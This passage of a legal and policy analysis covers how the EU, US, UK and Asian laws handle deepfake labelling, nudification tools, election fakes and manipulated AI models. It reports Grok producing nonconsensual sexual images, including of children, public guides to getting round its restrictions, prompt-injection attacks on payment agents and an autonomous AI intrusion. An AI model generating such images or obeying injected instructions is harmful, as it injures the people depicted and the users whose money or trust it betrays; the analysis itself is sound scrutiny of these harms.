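Whether the person who posts the clip must label it depends on why they made it. If they work for a political consultancy or a foreign government, they are a deployer and must label it. This applies even if they are abroad, because the Commission treats anyone who posts a deepfake on the open internet as foreseeing that Europeans will see it. But an authority can't fine someone it can't identify, and it would struggle to collect a fine from an operative in Moscow. Kovalchuk makes the same point about foreign states, and adds that the Act has almost no practical reach over someone who runs a modified open-weight model privately. A clip made that way might not carry a mark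 either.

A person acting privately has no duty to label a deepfake. The Act exempts "purely personal, non-professional" use, and the Commission's examples include deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. The number of viewers doesn't matter, although someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional. Conventus Law, a legal publication, understood an earlier draft to limit the exemption where the activity affects the public.

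The exemption for personal use keeps regulators away from Christmas cards and jokes among friends, and fining thousands of ordinary users for missing labels would be unpopular and impractical. But the exemption also covers a partisan whose homemade fake reaches a million voters. It makes violations hard to prove too, because an anonymous professional can look exactly like a private citizen.

The platform isn't a deployer, because it only distributes what somebody else made. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but a platform that strips the mark while compressing the video doesn't breach Article 50. A rival campaign that reposts the clip isn't a deployer either, provided it had no say in how the clip was made.

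The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. They may choose to mark realistic fakes prominently, including those made without AI, which Article 50 doesn't cover. But marking is one option among several, so a regulator would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate, and one unlabelled video probably wouldn't prove that. A platform that offers its own generator, as Meta does, is also a provider and must mark what that generator makes.

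Everyone involved could obey Article 50 and viewers might still see no label. This could happen if the provider adds a hidden mark, a private individual posts the clip, and the platform doesn't read the mark.

### The same fake in California and Asia

Other governments have put more of the burden on platforms.

| Law | Who must act | What needs a mark or label | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
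| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and professional users | Synthetic media and text; visible labels for deepfakes and some text | National authorities and, for some systems, the AI Office |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | Images, video and audio | The attorney general and local government lawyers |
| China's labelling measures | Providers, platforms and people who post | Synthetic text, images, audio and video | The internet regulator and other agencies |
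| India's IT rules | Platforms and services that offer AI tools | Realistic synthetic images, audio and video | The IT ministry, and courts when a platform loses its immunity |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that offer AI products | Generated content, with a clear notice on realistic fakes | The science ministry |

California's law is the closest to the EU's rule for providers. A large provider must put hidden provenance data in its output, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. The law doesn't require people who post fakes to label them. From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data and show users what they find. If the bribery clip still had its provenance data when someone uploaded it, viewers in California should then be able to see where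 it came from.

As written, China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, leave the fewest gaps. Providers must add hidden metadata and, for many kinds of content, a visible label. People who post AI content must declare it, whether or not they are professionals. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and label any content that contains it. If there is no metadata but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content.

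India adopted a similar approach in February 2026. Its largest social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content. A platform that knowingly lets violations through can lose its protection from liability for what users post, which could cost it far more than a fixed fine.

South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to businesses that offer AI products and leaves out people who only use them. Fines can't exceed 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

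Under the Chinese and Indian rules, platforms could still label the bribery clip if its maker had removed the mark, but they would have to rely on detectors that make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe, the politician could cite the platform's label as evidence that the recording was fake.

### Can there be too many labels?

Google and Meta both criticised the EU's approach when they signed the Code in July. Massin, who heads Google's relations with EU institutions, warned that a flood of overlapping labels and legal disclosures would make it harder for people to get clear context. Meta said a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land (2026). Both companies also complained about regulatory complexity, which burdens them rather than viewers.

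The European Commission had set out its position in June, before these statements, in its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It said that the Code adds no duties beyond those in the Act, and that the optional icon would help deployers label content consistently. A common icon would make labels more uniform but would not reduce their number.

Judging by Indicator's audits, missing labels are the bigger problem at the moment. The companies' worry could become more serious if compliance improves, because the Commission defines deepfakes so broadly that they include an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is. A hamburger advertisement and a video of a candidate taking a bribe could then carry the same icon, and people who had seen it on hundreds of advertisements might pay little attention to it on the video.

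## When can the law ban a deepfake or have it removed?

The law can often get a sexual deepfake removed, but it can rarely ban a political one, especially in the United States, where a federal court has struck down California's two main attempts. Enforcement can be slow even where the law is clear. In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, began altering photographs to undress the people in them. The British regulator had not ruled by mid-October 2026, and the European Union's investigation was still open that December.

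### Consent is easier to judge than truth

A court judging a sexual deepfake has to decide whether it shows a real person, whether it is intimate and whether that person agreed to it. The victim can usually settle the last question. The court doesn't have to decide whether the image is true, and labeling it "AI-generated" doesn't remove the harm.

Consent is a poor test for whether to ban a political deepfake, because few politicians would agree to be mocked. Banning only false or deceptive deepfakes would instead require a court or an official to separate lies from exaggeration, satire and disputed opinion, often in the middle of a campaign.

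In the US, the First Amendment also protects a good deal of false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. Governments can still punish narrower kinds of falsehood, such as fraud and defamation. A politician who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The fabricated accusation against James Talarico might well meet that standard, but someone would first have to find out who made the video.

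### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, people can go to prison for publishing intimate images, genuine or AI-made, without the consent of the person shown. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to give victims a way to request removal. Platforms must take down the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The duty applies to most websites and apps where users post their own material, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) by the law firm Orrick.

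The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' duties. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million if each counted as one violation.

So far the FTC has mostly sent reminders and warnings. Shortly before the deadline it wrote to large platforms, including Meta, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. On the day enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a complaints website. It then warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC noted that these companies seemed to offer victims no way to request removal, but its letters made no formal finding that anyone had broken the law. In September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*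 (2026), it was asking the public to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit.

That is a reasonable start for a law a few months old, but none of these steps is a penalty. The Act also leaves much of the work to victims. They have to find the image before they can report it, and someone can post an altered copy that the platform doesn't recognise as identical. A picture can also spread very widely online in 48 hours. A tool that shows its pictures only to the user who requested them may not be a "platform" under the Act.

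### Banning the tool

The EU has gone further by banning some of the tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

A company can't offer a system intended for this purpose. It also can't offer a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing it. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds, and the company must correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

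A generator might still meet this standard if it fails once against an elaborate new attack, but probably not if users can get past its safeguards whenever they rephrase a request.

The ban is harder to apply to open-weight models. It covers a general model only if the model can produce the material without "significant technical modification", and regulators must consider how the developer released it. That should protect a developer whose model someone else has substantially rebuilt. But fairly light retraining can weaken a model's refusals, and the regulation doesn't define how much retraining counts as significant. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the law was final, AlgorithmWatch asked legislators to define consent precisely, limit liability to systems without adequate safeguards and avoid overregulating open-source AI. The final text does much of this,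 though its treatment of open-source AI remains vague.

The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that small firms face the lower of the two figures, as they do under the labelling rules. A company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €140,000, even if a nudify app were its only business. For such a company, an order to withdraw the app would matter more than the fine.

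National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). On the day the ban began, the European Commission also demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). This may be efficient, because most people find apps through a few large stores and advertising networks. Companies must already obey the ban, although regulators haven't fully explained its standard and the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until January 8, 2027 (Techkoll, 2026, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*).

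### Grok's pictures and the regulators' calendar

The Grok case is the main test so far of how quickly regulators can act. In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced images of them undressed or in sexual poses. The altered images appeared on X, where the victims had posted the originals.

AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets from December 25 to January 1. In 53% of the images, people wore "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok made at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. "At least" is too strong, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated the figure from a sample. The Center estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised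 images in total over 11 days. Even if the figure for children were ten times too high, Grok would have made about 200 sexual abuse images of children a day.

The table counts days from December 25, the first day in the AI Forensics sample.

| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 5, 2026 | 11 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of January 9 for a reply |
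| January 12 | 18 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| By January 16 | 22 | X says Grok will stop "undressing" real people where that is illegal |
| January 26 | 32 | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| February 3 | 40 | The UK's data protection regulator opens an investigation |
| October 14 | 293 | Ofcom announces that it has reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law |
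| December 3 | 343 | The Commission's investigation is still open |

Ofcom opened its case only a week after first contacting X, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia acted even faster, temporarily blocking Grok on January 10 and 11.

X also changed the feature within about three weeks, but according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), it promised the change only for places where digitally undressing people was illegal. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were public.

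Reaching a decision has taken far longer. Ofcom took 275 days to get from opening its case to announcing the deciding stage. Before it can make a final finding that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond. Ofcom (2026) argued in its February update that a fair process makes decisions more likely to survive a challenge. That justifies some delay, but it does little to help someone whose picture is already circulating. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*.

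The Commission's earlier case against X suggests the wait could be long. It opened that case in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later for transparency breaches unrelated to Grok. It accepted X's proposed remedies only in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

An investigation can still change a company's behaviour before any fine. After Ofcom found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age, X changed its systems and Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The financial risk may be having some effect too. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market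 listing documents.

### What the investigators couldn't reach

Part of the delay comes from the process, but the law also had gaps. Ofcom could investigate pictures that people shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service. The UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in certain cases, such as when users can share the results with each other or when the chatbot searches the web. A picture that someone makes in a private conversation with a chatbot mostly falls outside the Act. If the picture is pornographic, the Act does apply, but the main duty is to keep children from seeing it. Since February 6, it has been a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, but the police enforce that law, not Ofcom.

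The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce systemic risks, including this kind of danger. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected that X had to assess it. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in chatbot out of their reports.

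Vergnolle also asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced the law it had. I think the ban adds something, because the Digital Services Act regulates large platforms, while many nudify apps are small and host nothing publicly. But national authorities now have to enforce the ban, and they could easily be as slow as the Commission.

The ban may also miss many pictures like those Grok made. It applies to realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, and the regulation expressly excludes partly nude pictures that do neither. If Grok put a woman in a bikini without her consent, the picture would probably fall outside the ban, however humiliating she found it. The American law also requires nudity or sexual conduct. Images of children come under separate rules. A wider ban would cover more victims, but it would have to distinguish abuse from swimwear advertising,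 virtual fitting rooms and jokes.

Minnesota's ban on nudification technology shows how hard it is to write such a law in the US. In July 2026, Grok's developer, xAI, asked a federal court to block the ban. Mike Masnick, a technology writer, has no sympathy for such apps and thinks Grok deserves "social shunning", but he argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A badly drafted ban could end up protecting the company it was meant to restrain, even in the area where the law is strongest.

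### California's election laws in court

More than half of US states have laws on deepfakes in elections. Most require a disclosure, while a few, including Texas and Minnesota, forbid some deceptive deepfakes in the weeks before a vote. California tried both approaches in 2024, and the best-known court rulings are about its laws.

The dispute began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a fake campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label, and Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal. In September, Newsom signed two bills, and Kohls sued. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and X later brought their own challenges.

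The first law, AB 2839, targeted people who distributed deceptive election content. For 120 days before an election, it banned realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, if the distributor knew the content was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. The law allowed satire only with a disclaimer at least as large as the largest other text in the video.

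Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. Because the law singled out speech by its content, the state had to show that it was the least restrictive way to protect elections. The judge thought California had less restrictive options, such as answering the fakes publicly and relying on existing defamation law. The law's exemption for satire wasn't enough, because the disclaimer it required would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video and undermined the parody.

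A smaller label might have had a better chance in court. In the 2024 ruling, the judge left in place a requirement that audio-only fakes include a spoken disclosure, though the final ruling the next year went further. The EU's labelling rules avoid this problem by letting an evidently satirical work carry its label in a way that doesn't spoil the joke.

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content and label other content. In August 2025, the judge struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents states from holding platforms liable for what their users post. The judge didn't decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. Congress can make exceptions to Section 230 but states can't, which helps explain why the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act can make platforms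 remove images when California couldn't enforce its own removal requirement. A federal law on political deepfakes might therefore avoid the conflict with Section 230, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

Minnesota's election deepfake law fared better at first. In January 2025, a federal judge refused to block it, but for procedural reasons and without ruling that it was constitutional. The judge found that Kohls, who had sued there too, hadn't shown that the law threatened the parodies, and that a legislator who joined the case had waited too long.

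### A fake president on the telephone

The clearest American penalty for an election deepfake came under a law about telephone calls. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to suggest they save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording.

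The calls appeared to come from the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, and in September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission used it to fine Kramer $6 million. The phone company that carried the calls had already agreed to pay $1 million. The fine against Kramer was for the false phone number, so the regulator didn't have to decide whether imitating a president is protected speech.

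The fine took eight months to impose, although Kramer had publicly admitted arranging the calls, and Kramer said it would go unpaid. The criminal case came much closer than the fine to the real complaint, which was that someone had faked the president's voice to keep people from voting. But in June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, after the defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't sanctioned it.

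This approach works only when the deceiver also breaks a rule about telephones, payments or identity. The people who posted the Talarico video on X, for example, didn't need a false caller ID.

### What Europe can demand of a platform

No equivalent of Section 230 stops the EU or the UK from regulating platforms in this way, but neither gives its regulator a general power to remove political lies.

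The Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to deal with those reports. The Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and to each country's own laws. A fabricated sexual assault accusation against a candidate would probably count as defamation in many countries, but a fake picture of an invented voter stuffing a ballot box might break no law because it harms no particular person.

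The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections, even when the content is lawful. The Commission can ask how a platform's recommendation system handles an unverified accusation, whether it has enough moderators who speak the language, and how quickly it responds to electoral authorities. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if the measures as a whole are inadequate. This avoids a ruling on each video, but the candidate in the video may get no quick help. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission fails to secure meaningful consequences in the Grok case, where the content is much more clearly illegal, the Act's ability to deal with disinformation will also be in doubt. The US government is also pressing Europe to enforce the Act less.

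In the UK, the Online Safety Act mainly requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and most political falsehoods are lawful. One exception is a message that the sender knows to be false and intends to cause real psychological or physical harm. Another is interference on behalf of a foreign state, which platforms must specifically guard against. If a Russian operation posted a video like the Talarico one about a British candidate, the foreign interference offence might apply, but a moderator would struggle to tell whether a foreign state was behind an anonymous post. Ofcom judges a platform's systems and doesn't order it to remove particular posts, according to its statement in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

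Britain also has a much older election law that fits some deepfakes well, and it doesn't depend on a definition of AI. It bans false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct made to affect the result, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe they were true. It doesn't cover false claims about a candidate's policies. In 2010, an election court used the law to remove Phil Woolas, a member of Parliament whose campaign had falsely accused an opponent of courting extremists. But the ruling came six months after the vote, and a court can't remove an anonymous account from office.

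### Should more political fakes be illegal?

Opponents of bans worry most about who would use them. An official who can order a video removed in the last week of a campaign may belong to the party the video attacks. Newsom had publicly complained about Kohls's parody before signing the bills, and in 2025 Trump told Congress that he planned to use the TAKE IT DOWN Act himself, saying he was treated unfairly online. That Act covers only intimate images, but a platform with 48 hours to respond has good reason to remove a lawful picture rather than dispute the request. The Act protects platforms that remove content in good faith and doesn't guarantee users an appeal when a lawful post is removed. People would be much more tempted to file false reports under a similar law that covered political content.

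Bans may also harm free speech more than they protect elections, because there is little evidence that deepfakes change election results. Even without a ban, voters can hear a denial and journalists can investigate.

The best reply is that a deepfake, unlike an ordinary political lie, fabricates evidence by showing a real person saying something they never said. A voter who believes the video treats it as a record of what the candidate said, not as an opinion to weigh against others. Counterspeech also needs time, which the target doesn't have if the fake appears the day before the vote. And defamation and fraud laws have long restricted some false speech without destroying political debate.

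The EU's regulation similarly accepts that its nudification ban restricts free expression, but argues that the restriction is proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows material made with consent and asks providers for reasonable safeguards. A political deepfake law could likewise cover only realistic fakes of a real person's words or actions. It could also require proof that the maker meant to deceive voters, exempt anything a reasonable viewer would take as satire, and leave the decision to a judge. A ban on lies about when or how to vote would be even easier to justify, because anyone can check such claims and hardly any satire depends on them. The US Supreme Court suggested in 2018 that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures.

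Such a law would have a better chance in an American court than AB 2839 did, though I'm not confident it would survive. It would also cover fewer fakes. Kohls's parody would be legal, as it should be, but so would an invented scene of ballot stuffing with no identifiable person in it. The makers of the Talarico video would be guilty and probably out of reach. If Congress allowed it, a judge could still order the platform to remove the video, but even a hearing within 48 hours would have come after the first 850,000 views.

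## Which rules make a company answerable when its model is manipulated?

Hardly any rules deal directly with manipulated models. The closest ones cover specialised high-risk systems or catastrophes, so a company usually breaks no AI law when its chatbot repeats planted propaganda. When a manipulated AI agent loses someone's money, ordinary contract and liability law determines who pays, and a person using the agent directly may well get nothing back.

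### A robustness duty that starts in 2027

The most direct rule is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a high-risk system to withstand outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general duty seems broad enough to cover it.

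Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control, and those intended to influence how people vote. The voting category would cover a chatbot that a campaign built to win over voters, but not Gemini or Copilot, because nobody offers them for that purpose.

The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed it to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duty will not apply to most systems already on the market by then unless their makers significantly change the design.

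Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only bought itself time. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay doesn't fix. People who want stronger protection could also object to the delay, because for another year the Act won't require a company selling hiring software to protect it from data poisoning.

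### Testing the largest models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

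A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, separate from the one on labelling, explains how to meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, hacking and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also check that their safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

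"Harmful manipulation" in the Code means a model manipulating people, specifically by distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Gemini didn't need that ability to repeat the false accusation against James Talarico. The Act's preamble mentions disinformation as a possible systemic risk, so a regulator could argue that a very widely used assistant has to guard against planted claims. But the Act ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities, and poor handling of search results is not such a capability.

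The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models and require corrections. In serious cases, it can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

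So far the office has preferred talks to formal cases. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Private talks may well get a weakness fixed faster than a formal case would, but outsiders can't tell whether they did. Days before the powers took effect, an AI system carried out what the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, called the first autonomous intrusion on record. The alliance complained to Tech Policy Press that "Europe's response to it has been silence." The Commission's best-known chatbot case, the Grok investigation, uses the Digital Services Act instead.

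### American laws about catastrophe

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and that states supply many of the binding rules. They add that existing policies in many countries often do not cover who should authorise, monitor and stop an AI agent.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of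 up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in annual revenue would be €300 million.

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. The dispute shows how SB 53 can turn a company's voluntary promise into a legal duty, though a company can avoid the duty by promising less.

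New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it to resemble SB 53, but companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

Both laws set a very high threshold for catastrophe. To qualify under SB 53, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. If a criminal sent a prompt injection to 10,000 people whose agents can make payments, and it worked on 0.5% of them, with each victim losing $5,000, the total loss would be $250,000. To reach $1 billion at the same rate, the criminal would have to target 40 million people.

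The kind of harm also matters, because SB 53 treats an event as a catastrophe only if the model gave expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A deepfake that started a deadly riot would probably not qualify, however many people died. Such a narrow law is defensible, because a lawsuit can't repair a catastrophe and most smaller harms already have some legal remedy. But the narrow scope means neither state's frontier law would have required anything of Google or Microsoft after the Talarico answers.

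### Promises to consumers

Consumer-protection law has no such threshold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any business that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly, and states have similar laws. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%. A company could face the same kind of case if it sold an agent as safe to leave alone with a bank account while its own tests showed otherwise.

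Deception law mainly punishes companies for misleading promises, though. Anthropic published the success rate of attacks on its browser agent and called the risk meaningful, so it would be hard to accuse the company of misleading anyone about it. A company whose product was much easier to attack could also protect itself by warning its customers.

The FTC can charge a company with unfairness even if the company broke no promise. In 2015, a federal appeals court let the agency bring such a charge against the hotel group Wyndham over poor computer security that had exposed customers' payment details. The FTC has to show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that no benefit outweighs. Stolen money or medical records would count, but a court couldn't easily measure the harm to someone who reads a model's false answer about a candidate.

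Letting officials punish political answers as consumer fraud is also risky. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested the rankings might be a deceptive business practice. An official with a general power over "manipulated" chatbots could use that power in the same way.

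| Rule | Models covered | Duty most relevant to manipulation | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems | Resist poisoning and malicious inputs | Mainly national authorities | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | The most advanced general-purpose models | Adversarial testing and incident reports | AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
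| SB 53 | Models trained with over 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks | California's attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, with faster incident reports | New York's attorney general and a new state office | Starts January 2027 |
| US consumer-protection law | Any commercial product | No deceptive claims or unfair practices | FTC and state attorneys general | In force |

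### Two companies, two views of persuasion

SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, so what those frameworks cover matters. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main risks, and the company rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "medium". OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 because it decided that persuasion didn't fit the revised framework's focus on severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

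Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It was concerned that someone could misuse a highly manipulative model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google had been studying how models manipulate people and thought it could begin to measure this, though it called the approach exploratory. In November 2025 it tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that the model was below the framework's threshold for harmful manipulation.

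OpenAI still seems to divide the risks as it did in 2025. The defences it described for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 reserve the strongest filters for biology, chemistry and hacking. Because OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage rules, no persuasion test result obliges it to hold back a model, though it has a point that persuasion is hard to measure and that one persuasive conversation doesn't kill anybody. The companies differ less in Europe, because OpenAI signed the EU's Code after dropping persuasion and so has to assess harmful manipulation there.

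Neither framework would have done much about the Talarico answers, because Google's category and the EU Code's both concern how persuasive a model is.

### What OpenAI caught, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI investigates misuse instead of tracking persuasion, and its report of October 8, 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, shows what this can achieve. The Iranian operatives used seven invented reporters to place almost 100 articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, in about a dozen outlets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI also shut down a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The Russians also made fake audio, including a clip of a Bolivian water company employee saying the government was about to cut off La Paz's water.

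Journalists could confirm part of the Iranian story because the articles were public. NBC News found at least 21 of them, about a fifth of OpenAI's total, under four of the invented names at the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that has since removed the author pages. Another persona had posted on Daily Kos, an American site. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), those posts were in a community section where anyone can publish without review, so getting them published was less of an achievement than it sounds.

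Outsiders could not check who was behind the accounts or how the operatives had used ChatGPT, because only OpenAI has the account records. OpenAI couldn't identify the operator and said only that the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire. It also rated the operation's impact itself, at 4 out of 6, although Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. The rating seems to reflect where the articles appeared more than how many people they influenced. OpenAI gave the Russian operation a 5. One of that operation's tricks had led a Peruvian school to hold an event featuring the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to reports of it.

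OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing in its report that its product had helped propagandists get published, and for pointing out events the Russians had falsely claimed to have caused. But nobody can tell how many operations OpenAI missed. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses, and Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. A more careful group could write its own reports and use a downloaded model for the rest.

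No rule in the table clearly required OpenAI to look for these operations or to publish what it found. The company could stop doing both at any time, and a competitor can avoid embarrassing disclosures by never looking.

### Less help from Washington

A government can sometimes supply what a company lacks, such as intelligence about who is paying for an operation. The US government has cut back much of this work. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which the Brennan Center says had shared information with state and local officials and social media companies. Her order, quoted in NPR's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump*, cited more pressing priorities and the risk of "further weaponization". Many Republicans believed such units had pushed platforms to remove lawful speech.

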